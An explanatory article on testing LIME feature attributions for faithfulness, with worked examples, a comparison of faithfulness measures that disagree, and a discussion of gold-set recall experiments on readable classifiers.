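# Testing local explanations such as LIME against known features: faithfulness, trustworthiness and gold-standard recovery

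## How LIME explains a prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Given one input and the model's output for it, LIME produces a short list of the input's features, such as the words of a review, each with a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. Researchers call this a feature attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that cited it by January 2025. LIME is post-hoc, meaning that it works on a trained model without altering it. It also treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

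A LIME explanation can be wrong, and the error is hard to catch because people can't directly see which words an opaque model relied on. Researchers therefore build test cases where they know part of the answer beforehand. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three such tests in simulation: recovering the features of a readable model, judging single predictions, and choosing between two models.

### Classifiers and the newsgroup example

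A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example reviews into positive and negative. A learning algorithm derives its rules from training examples that people have labelled, and the classifier usually returns a probability for each class. The simplest way to feed it text is as a bag of words, which records how often each vocabulary word occurs in a document but not the order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same representation. Each vocabulary word is a feature. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) puts the number of features in such models at between ten thousand and a million, so a reader would learn very little about one document from a list of every feature's weight.

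People often need the reasons for a single decision. Martens and Provost studied a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. A customer may want to know why the system blocked a particular page, a manager has to answer, and a developer has to find the fault if the block was a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. If the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, the doctor can compare it with medical knowledge of flu.

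"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, took its main text example from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts to internet discussion groups. It trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between classes, to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was correct on 94% of the posts held out from training. But LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with atheism or Christianity. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belong to the atheism class.

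The held-out score didn't reveal the problem because the held-out posts have the same headers. The word "posting" also appears in almost 20% of the test posts, but only twice in the Christianity class, according to O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a plain-language introduction by the same team. On web pages about the two subjects, which Ribeiro and colleagues collected separately, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above chance. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a similar problem in a different classifier, trained on four of the groups. That classifier's score dropped from 0.88 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect, when headers, signatures and quotations were stripped from the test posts.

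Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction, which means relying on it enough to act on it, as the doctor might, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A user may have reason to trust one prediction but not the model, since a classifier that relies on headers may still classify a particular post correctly from its content, and one sensible explanation is little evidence of how the model handles thousands of other inputs. They propose explaining individual predictions to help users decide whether to trust them, and presenting a selection of explanations that together cover the most important features to help users decide whether to trust the model.

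### From a document to a few weighted words

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier only for inputs close to the one in question, and using the surrogate's weights as the explanation.

For text, LIME first represents the document $x$ as a binary vector $x'$ with one entry for each distinct word, every entry set to 1. LIME uses this vector so that a person can understand the explanation. The model being explained may use a different representation, such as word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode how people use a word.

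LIME then makes altered copies of the document, called perturbed samples. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that the code first picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, then picks that many distinct words at random and removes every occurrence of each. Each copy $z$ has a binary vector $z'$, with a 0 for every missing word. LIME runs the model on each copy and records the probability of the class being explained. It needs nothing else from the model, so it works with any classifier that returns a number.

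A copy that has lost one word is better evidence about the original than a copy that has lost nearly all of them, and LIME weights the samples accordingly. The surrogate $g$ should make this weighted squared loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'\in\mathcal{Z}}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of perturbed samples, $f(z)$ is the explained model's probability for sample $z$, and $g(z')$ is the surrogate's estimate of that probability, found by adding the weights of the words still present. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original input $x$ and sample $z$, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a sample's influence decreases with distance. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors.

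Without a limit, the fit would give a weight to every word in the document, so Ribeiro and colleagues cap the explanation at $K$ words. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too much computation, so they use Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights. They start with a penalty heavy enough to make every weight zero, then lower it until $K$ words have non-zero weights. LIME uses Lasso only to choose the words. Because the penalty shrinks their weights, LIME then fits those $K$ words again by least squares, without the penalty.

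Suppose a classifier gives the review "great cast, dull plot" a 0.70 probability of being positive. This probability is invented, but the closeness weights below are calculated from the cosine distance and the LIME software's default width ($\sigma^2 = 0.125$ in the notation above). Deleting one of the four words gives a distance of $1-\sqrt{3/4}\approx 0.134$ and a weight of 0.87. Deleting two gives a distance of 0.293 and a weight of 0.50.

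| Sample | great | cast | dull | plot | Probability of positive | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great cast dull plot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| great cast plot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| cast dull plot | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| great dull plot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| great cast dull | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| cast plot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

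Let $K$ be 2. "Great" enters the Lasso first, because the probability varies most with it, and "dull" follows. Deleting "cast" or "plot" alone changes nothing, and both stay out. What remains is to find an intercept $b$, the surrogate's estimate when neither chosen word is present, and the weights of the two words. Three samples contain both "great" and "dull" and have the same probability, so their closeness weights add up to 2.74, and the loss becomes

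$$2.74(0.70-b-w_{great}-w_{dull})^2+0.87(0.95-b-w_{great})^2+0.87(0.10-b-w_{dull})^2+0.50(0.50-b)^2$$

The minimum is at $b = 0.436$, $w_{great} = 0.551$ and $w_{dull} = -0.299$. A reader would see two words with their weights, "great" at +0.55 and "dull" at −0.30.

For the full review, the surrogate's estimate is 0.436 + 0.551 − 0.299 = 0.688, close to the true 0.70. Its largest error is on "cast plot", the sample with the least weight, where it gives 0.436 instead of 0.50. No choice of weights would have removed the error altogether, because "great" adds 0.60 to this classifier's probability when "dull" is present but only 0.45 when it is absent. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient per word, so 0.551 is a compromise between the two. Ribeiro and colleagues write that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest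 measuring the surrogate's fit on the perturbed samples and showing the result to the user.

The weights can also all be zero. In the textbook chapter *LIME*, a decision tree classifies the YouTube comment "PSY is a good guy" as legitimate rather than spam. Deleting words from the comment never changes this classification, so LIME gives every word a weight of zero.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width $\sigma$, and the choice can change the sign of a word's weight. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight at a small width and a positive one at a larger width. The LIME package also now differs from the 2016 description. According to its documentation, it draws 5,000 samples by default and fits the weights by ridge regression, which adds a mild penalty to least squares. For explanations of more than six words, it replaces the Lasso step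 by fitting a model on all the words and keeping those with the largest weights. Mardaoui and Garreau argue that the ridge penalty has little effect with that many samples and a document of a few dozen distinct words. The change in how LIME selects words could matter more to a test that counts which words the explanation includes.

The other widely used attribution method is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It scores a feature by how much the model's expected output changes when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. These scores, called Shapley values in game theory, add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's recovers them if it uses a particular closeness weight and no limit on complexity. Computing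 Shapley values exactly is slow, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's lasting popularity partly to its speed, even though its explanations can change from one run to the next.

### The setup of the 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their simulated tests on two sets of product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. Each set has 2,000 reviews labeled positive or negative, and they used 1,600 for training and 400 for testing.

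They trained four kinds of classifier on bags of words. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the labels of the most similar training reviews. The support vector machine is the same type as in the newsgroup example, with a boundary that can curve. They also trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of 1,000 decision trees, on the average of each review's word embeddings. These features are numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so nobody could interpret the forest by inspecting it.

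Each explanation could list at most $K = 10$ words, and LIME drew $N = 15{,}000$ perturbed samples to produce each one. Explaining one classifier's predictions on all 400 test reviews in a set therefore took six million runs of that classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with three other methods. One, from *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), uses Parzen windows to build a single surrogate for the whole classifier. The classifier labels each training point, and each point has a bell-shaped influence on the space around it. The surrogate's probability for a class at any location is that class's share of the total influence there. The explanation is the gradient of this probability, meaning how fast it changes as each feature increases. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the ten features with the largest gradients, positive or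 negative. The single surrogate has to fit everywhere in a space of thousands of words, while LIME fits a new surrogate for each input. The Parzen method found few of the right features in their first test, probably, they thought, because such a high-dimensional classifier is hard to approximate.

The greedy method resembles that of Martens and Provost, who define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. The 2016 version removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the class changes or ten words are gone. On "great cast, dull plot", it would delete "great", the probability would fall to 0.10, and the procedure would stop. The explanation would omit "dull", although the classifier uses it. The last baseline picks ten words at random to show the score expected by chance.

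Ribeiro and colleagues scored one test by recall and another by F1, which combines recall with precision. Suppose a classifier is known to have used exactly four words of a review, called the gold set, and an explanation lists five words, three of which are in that set. Its precision, the share of listed words that are correct, is 3/5, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the gold set that it found, is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) \approx 0.67$, and is low if either one is low. An explanation that listed every word in the review would have a perfect recall of 1, so recall alone is meaningful only when the explanation's length is limited. The same measures apply to a user deciding which predictions to trust. Low precision then means that many of the predictions the user trusts are unreliable, and low recall means that the user rejects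 many reliable ones.

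## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons, so a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model may be the worst outcome.

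A faithful explanation can also look absurd. The header words in the newsgroup example made no sense as evidence of atheism, but the classifier's poor accuracy on web pages suggests that LIME described the classifier correctly.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. A list of ten words is far simpler than the model it describes, so it has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which any method fails. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or kind of input.

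### Comparing explanations with human judgement

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, scored LIME against people's opinions. Ten participants outlined the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. LIME then explained the predictions of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on the same photographs. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, roughly three-fifths of what LIME highlighted was outside the areas people chose (precision 0.39), and it missed about two-fifths of those areas (recall 0.58).

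Mohseni and Ragan took the low precision as a sign that LIME was highlighting irrelevant regions. In a picture of a cat, for instance, two of the highlighted patches weren't on the cat, but nobody knows whether Inception relied on them. If a classifier has learned to recognise cats partly from the sofas they sit on, a faithful explanation will highlight part of the sofa, which lowers its precision. Part of the mismatch may also arise because LIME highlights whole image segments, which can extend beyond a hand-drawn outline.

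Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to human-marked answers in general in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of methods for evaluating explanations. These answers don't account for a model's reliance on background, so an explanation that correctly reveals this reliance gets a low score. A high score is also ambiguous, because a method can get one by highlighting the centre of every picture. The figures of 0.39 and 0.58 therefore measure plausibility and don't establish how faithful LIME was to Inception.

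Measuring how well people perform with explanations doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at deciding which predictions to accept, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

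### Fit and stability

Researchers usually measure the surrogate's fit on the perturbed samples with $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the total variation in the model's outputs. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant.

Many researchers treat a high $R^2$ as evidence of faithfulness. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to fault detection in energy systems, infers from a high $R^2$ that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also treats a close match between surrogate and model as a sign of a trustworthy explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this practice assumes two models make the same predictions only if they reason in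 the same way. That assumption is doubtful, because a classifier that relied on headers and one that relied on content could agree on nearly every newsgroup post.

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) measured both fit and recall on models simple enough to read. On a diabetes dataset, LIME's surrogate for a logistic regression had an average $R^2$ of 0.99 but recovered 88% of the important features. Its surrogate for a decision tree had an average $R^2$ of 0.46 but recovered 94%. The recall figures aren't strictly comparable, because the explanations used four features for the regression and three for the tree. Still, fit was a poor guide to recall in these two cases. One likely reason is that a surrogate can omit a feature with a small effect and barely lower its $R^2$. A tree's output also jumps at thresholds, which a linear surrogate can't reproduce even when it has picked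 out the right features.

$R^2$ is more useful for choosing LIME's settings, and Gaudel and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. When they varied the width of the neighbourhood for a single model, the explanation overlapped most with the known important regions at about the width where $R^2$ was highest. The width matters because a very small one puts almost all the weight on the original input and leaves the surrogate with nothing to learn from. In one of their examples, on a wine dataset, this made every coefficient zero.

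LIME's surrogate can also fit LIME's own samples well but fit poorly close to the input. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured the surrogate's accuracy within a fixed radius of each input, on a simple artificial dataset. Features that mattered across the whole dataset had influenced the surrogate, which made it less accurate close to the input.

An explanation method can be stable without being faithful. A method that always listed the first ten words of a document would be perfectly stable but give the user no information about the model. Researchers measure LIME's stability by running it repeatedly on the same input, with new random samples each time, and comparing the weights. The energy study repeated each explanation ten times.

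LIME can make the same error repeatedly, as Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) showed with artificial data in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*. They used three of eight features to divide the data into six regions, and labelled the points in each region by a different rule based on three features. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In three regions, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the data rather than those in the local rule. When they shrank the sampling range to a tenth of its default at one of these points, LIME selected the local features.

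In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues nonetheless call a set of LIME explanations trustworthy partly because they were stable. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. LIME chose much the same features in 50 runs, including race and age, and did so for two different defendants. But they had no known answer to compare these explanations with, and in their own tests on artificial data, LIME had produced repeated explanations that missed the local rule.

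One could also defend LIME's answer on the artificial data, because the dividing features matter to the prediction by determining which rule applies. Whether LIME was wrong depends on what a reader takes the explanation to mean.

### Two things an explanation can mean

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An additive explanation gives each feature a weight for its average contribution over many altered copies of the input, and the weights add up to roughly the model's output. LIME and SHAP are additive methods. A selection explanation is a small set of features that would produce nearly the same output by themselves.

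Their example is a model that scores film reviews from 0 to 1 by three rules, applied in order:

- If the review contains "very good", the score is 0.9.
- Otherwise, if it contains "nice", the score is 0.7.
- Otherwise, if it contains "good", the score is 0.6.

Any other review gets 0. The first review to explain is "The movie was good, it was actually nice", which scores 0.7.

Camburu and colleagues use Shapley values as the additive explanation. If $m(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, the weight of word $i$ is

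$$w_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[m(S\cup\{i\})-m(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in score when word $i$ joins the words in $S$, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those words come before it. Only "nice" and "good" ever affect this review's score, so the other words get zero and we can ignore them. That leaves two orders, each with a weight of one half:

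$$w_{nice}=\tfrac12(0.7-0)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.6)=0.4$$

$$w_{good}=\tfrac12(0.6-0)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.7)=0.3$$

The selection explanation is just "nice", because that word alone gives 0.7. Both answers are defensible. "Good" made no difference to the model's score, but if someone deleted "nice", the score would still be 0.6 because of "good".

The additive weights also depend on how much each altered copy counts in the fit. Suppose LIME counted almost nothing but the full review and the copies missing just one of the two words. Deleting "nice" lowers the score by 0.1 and deleting "good" does nothing, so the weights would be close to 0.1 for "nice" and 0 for "good", instead of 0.4 and 0.3.

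The second review is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. Three words matter now, and they can become available in six orders. The table shows how much each word adds to the score when it becomes available.

| Order of arrival | "nice" | "very" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
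| very, good, nice | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **0.367** | **0.117** | **0.417** |

"Good" now ranks above "nice", the reverse of their order in the first review. The additive explanation gives "nice" about three times the weight of "very", but the selection explanation consists of "very" and "good" and leaves out "nice".

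In a follow-up, *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) argue that such a prediction has at least two correct explanations, and that sometimes neither is enough. Another of their invented models rates a beer by adding up its scores for appearance, smell and taste. A review that mentions an "amazing appearance" (+1), a "good smell" (+0.6) and a "bad taste" (−0.6) gets a total of 1. "Amazing appearance" alone gives 1, so the selection explanation omits smell and taste, although the model counted both. The Shapley values include all three aspects but give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, which wrongly suggests that smell affects the model's rating more than taste does.

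A selection explanation can also be unstable without being wrong. A related model scores only the taste of the beer, and for "Tastes good, refreshing" either adjective is enough to produce the full score of 0.6. A method that named "good" in one run and "refreshing" in the next would have given a sufficient set both times.

### Measures that disagree

Researchers can't compare an explanation with an opaque model's rules, so they alter the input and watch how the output changes. Three common measures do this in different ways. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output being explained.

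*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced infidelity, which tests whether the weights predict changes in the score:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of weights and $I$ is a random change to the input. If $I$ marks the deleted words, then $\phi^{\top}I$ is the sum of their weights, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop in the score. Lower infidelity is better.

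The other two measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models. They apply to a set of selected features, $R$:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the features in $R$ remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when only those features are removed, so higher is better.

These measures can conflict even on the film-review model. For the second review, the selection explanation "very" and "good" has a sufficiency of 0, because those words alone still score 0.9. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.2, because "nice" keeps the score at 0.7 when those two words are removed. The two words with the largest additive weights, "nice" and "good", have a worse sufficiency of 0.2 but a better comprehensiveness of 0.9, because removing them lowers the score to 0.

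In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They compare three explanations, using single-feature removals for infidelity and the two highest-weighted features for the other two measures.

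| Weights for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure has a different winner. In the last two rows, for example, features 2 and 3 alone give a score of 7, against 6 for features 3 and 4, so features 2 and 3 rank higher on sufficiency. Removing features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, whereas removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 1, so features 3 and 4 rank higher on comprehensiveness. The model isn't obviously peculiar, since adding a feature never lowers its score. Dividing all the scores and weights by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.

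Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that proposed more than 400 measures for evaluating explanations automatically. They sorted the measures into 41 groups, of which 18 directly address faithfulness (which they call fidelity) and three more do so in part. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score. They advise using several complementary measures and comparing the results with a random baseline, but they didn't test which measures agree in practice.

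Explanation methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that every method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

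Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified", because it requires an accurate account of the model's behaviour but doesn't settle what the account is about. A list of features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The measures test different statements, so better measurement won't make them agree. Someone has to decide which statement matters for the purpose, and then an explanation can be plainly right or wrong.

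Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were mistaken, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

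The purpose of the notice settles some of the choices. The notice should compare the applicant with someone who was approved, preferably by a narrow margin, because the applicant wants to know what fell short. But Shanklin and colleagues admit that the purpose doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. Ranking reasons by how much correcting each one would help also fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting just one achieves nothing and neither would appear in the notice.

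### What a known answer settles

Faithfulness may be hard to test only because researchers don't know how the model works. With a readable model, they could look up the features it used and score explanations against that gold set, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in their first test.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, applied this reasoning to measures of fidelity. They trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, took the explanation of each prediction directly from the tree, and scored it with four measures, including infidelity. Since the explanations were correct by construction, each measure should have given a perfect score. None did, and the best was about 30% off. They concluded that current measures aren't reliable enough for real use.

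However, a decision tree doesn't come with a list of weights for each prediction, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had to devise one. They counted every pixel that the tree tested on the way to its output and weighted it by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels were at that test. This is a reasonable record of the tree's steps, but it doesn't predict how the output would change if a pixel changed. A pixel on the path can have no effect if both branches below it end in the same value. Infidelity would penalise these weights even if it were working as intended. Some of the 30% may therefore arise because the weights and the measure describe different things, and the experiment can't separate that from a real fault in the measures.

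The same difficulty arises with the film-review model, even though anyone can read all of it. For the first review, the gold set contains only "nice" if it is defined as the words that triggered the rule, but both "nice" and "good" if it is defined as the words that could affect the score. An explanation that listed only "nice" would have a recall of 1 under the first definition and 0.5 under the second.

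For many inputs the definitions agree. If the review is "The movie was good", both give "good". They also both exclude words that the model never uses, such as "movie", which can't change the score in any combination. A known answer is most reliable for catching explanations that wrongly include such words. Camburu and colleagues limited their 2019 test on a neural network to this kind of error, which they counted only when an explanation ranked a word with no effect first or above a word with a clear effect.

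## Recovering the features that a readable model uses

In their first simulated experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used models simple enough for a person to look up the words behind each prediction. They trained a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression, which gives most words a coefficient of exactly zero, on the book and DVD reviews, and limited each model to ten words per prediction. For each test review, they measured how much of the gold set, the words the model used, appeared in the explanation.

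LIME's explanations contained more than 90% of the gold set on average, for both models and both sets of reviews. The greedy and Parzen methods had similar scores on the logistic regression, but the greedy method did much worse than Parzen on the trees. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that LIME's explanations are "quite faithful to the model". They had chosen the settings of LIME and Parzen by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the data, so the result is for a tuned version of LIME.

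In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) argue for testing explanation methods on simple models because there is no reason to trust a method on a deep neural network if it can't explain a linear model that people already understand. Failing such a test is a reason to doubt the method everywhere, but passing is only a minimum requirement.

Ribeiro and colleagues say the greedy method does poorly on trees because it changes one word at a time, which often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. A small tree from Mardaoui and Garreau has this property. It returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and otherwise returns 0. If a review contains all three words, deleting "food" leaves the output at 1 because the other two remain, and deleting either of those leaves it at 1 because "food" remains. The greedy method starts with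 the word whose deletion lowers the output most, but no single deletion lowers it here, so the first choice is arbitrary.

On average, LIME deletes half of the distinct words in each copy. In a long review, about 42% of the copies would lack "food" and at least one of the other two words, so the model would output 0 for them. LIME can then use the regression to identify which words those copies are missing.

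Deleting any gold word changes a logistic regression's predicted probability, and the greedy method can use that change to look for gold words. It still missed some, probably for the same reason that it missed "dull" in the earlier example. The Parzen method's single surrogate had to cover a vocabulary of about 20,000 words.

### What recall counts

The score for a set of $n$ test reviews is the average

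$$\text{Recall}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|E_i\cap G_i|}{|G_i|}$$

where $G_i$ is the gold set for review $i$ and $E_i$ is the set of words in its explanation. Nothing in the formula penalises a wrong word. If the model used three words and the explanation lists those three along with seven that the model ignores, the recall is 1, although 70% of the explanation is wrong.

The formula also leaves out the weights. Suppose a logistic regression for book reviews has coefficients of +2 for "great", −1.5 for "dull" and −0.5 for "slow". An explanation that lists all three words has a recall of 1, even if it ranks "slow" first and gives "dull" a positive weight. A reader would then wrongly think that the word "dull" makes the model more likely to predict a positive review.

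These gaps matter more when the gold sets are small, and in this experiment they averaged only two to three words for the logistic regression and about 1.5 for the trees. *How do you explain that?* (Maas, 2020), an internship report for Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the consultancy Accenture, reports these averages from a rerun of the published code. Each explanation had ten slots, so even a perfect explanation that filled every slot would have had a precision of only about 0.15 on the trees. Maas notes that this would have made precision an unfair score.

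The logistic regression's gold sets were small because of how the code enforced the ten-word limit. It increases the penalty on the coefficients until the model uses no more than ten words in any review, so the review with the most gold words determines how sparse the model is for all the others. The penalty is L1, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Maas points out that the 2016 paper describes an L2 penalty, which shrinks coefficients but rarely removes them. There seems to be no real conflict, since the instructions for the published code, *lime experiments*, list an L1 model for this experiment and a separate logistic regression for the next one.

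A review with one or two gold words can only have a recall of 0, 0.5 or 1. If every review had a single gold word, an average recall of 0.9 would mean that LIME missed that word in one review out of ten.

Random guessing can also recover gold words. If an explanation lists $K$ words chosen at random from a review's $d$ distinct words, each gold word has a probability of $K/d$ of being listed, so the expected recall is $K/d$ whatever the size of the gold set. With $K = 10$, that is 0.10 for a review of 100 distinct words, 0.29 for one of 35 and 0.50 for one of 20. If a review has ten or fewer distinct words, any method that lists as many words as it can has a recall of 1. LIME's 90% is well above chance for reviews of ordinary length, but it would be closer to chance on a set of very short ones.

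Maas repeated the test on artificial data with 50 features, where ten random picks would have an expected recall of 0.20. The Parzen method's recall fell below this chance level, to under 0.15, in some cases where the data included redundant features built as combinations of the informative ones.

Maas then made the original test harder by relaxing the penalty until the logistic regression used an average of about ten words per review. The gold sets averaged 9.5 words for books and 9.8 for DVDs. For some reviews the model used more than 50 words, and Maas kept only the ten most important. Every method's recall fell. SHAP no longer found every gold word, as it had in the original test, but it still had the highest recall on the logistic regression. Maas left the trees unchanged, because trees with longer paths would no longer have resembled those that people build in practice, so LIME remained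 the best on them.

The rerun also included reviews of kitchen products. Ribeiro and colleagues had left these out for lack of space and said that the results were similar. For the logistic regression on that set, Parzen had higher recall than LIME.

Maas also scored the order of the words, using normalised discounted cumulative gain. This measure comes from search engines and gives less credit to a correct result the further down the list it is, with 1 for a perfect order. With the larger gold sets, SHAP scored at least 0.90 on the logistic regression, while LIME and Parzen scored below 0.80. The best score on the trees was 0.73, which is harder to interpret because a tree doesn't rank the words behind one prediction. Maas had to use each word's importance in the whole tree, which may differ from its importance for the review in question. The logistic regression doesn't have this problem,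 and on that model LIME was clearly better at finding the right words than at ordering them.

### Words that the review does not contain

A tree's prediction can depend on words that are missing from a review. If the tree first tests for "waste" and the review doesn't contain it, the review goes down the "no" branch. Adding "waste" would send it down the other branch, which might lead to the opposite prediction. LIME only deletes words, so none of its altered copies of the review contain "waste", and its explanation can't list the word.

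For the same reason, Mardaoui and Garreau need to analyze only the document's own words. A test for any other word has the same answer in every sample LIME generates, so the tree shrinks to the part those samples can reach.

The 2016 paper doesn't explain how it counted words that a tree tests for but the review lacks. Judging by the numbers, it probably left them out of the gold sets. A review contains a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, so most of a tree's tests will be for words it lacks, and LIME could hardly have reached 90% if the gold set had included them. The size of the gold sets is also a strong clue. Maas reports that the complete trees used more than 200 different words. A tree like that has more than 200 endpoints, so even if it were perfectly balanced, a review would go through seven or eight tests. The average gold set had only about 1.5 words, which makes sense if a tested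 word counts only when the review contains it. A very lopsided tree could classify most reviews after one or two tests, but sentiment is rarely that easy to judge.

Leaving out absent words is a fair way to compare methods that only delete words, but it means the 90% covers only part of what the trees did. A tree may classify a review as positive mainly because the review lacks "waste", "boring" and "disappointing", and LIME's explanation would not show this. The YouTube comment that got a weight of zero for every word may be another example. If a review contains none of the words on its path, its gold set is empty and its recall is 0/0, so the experimenter has to drop the review or assign it a score.

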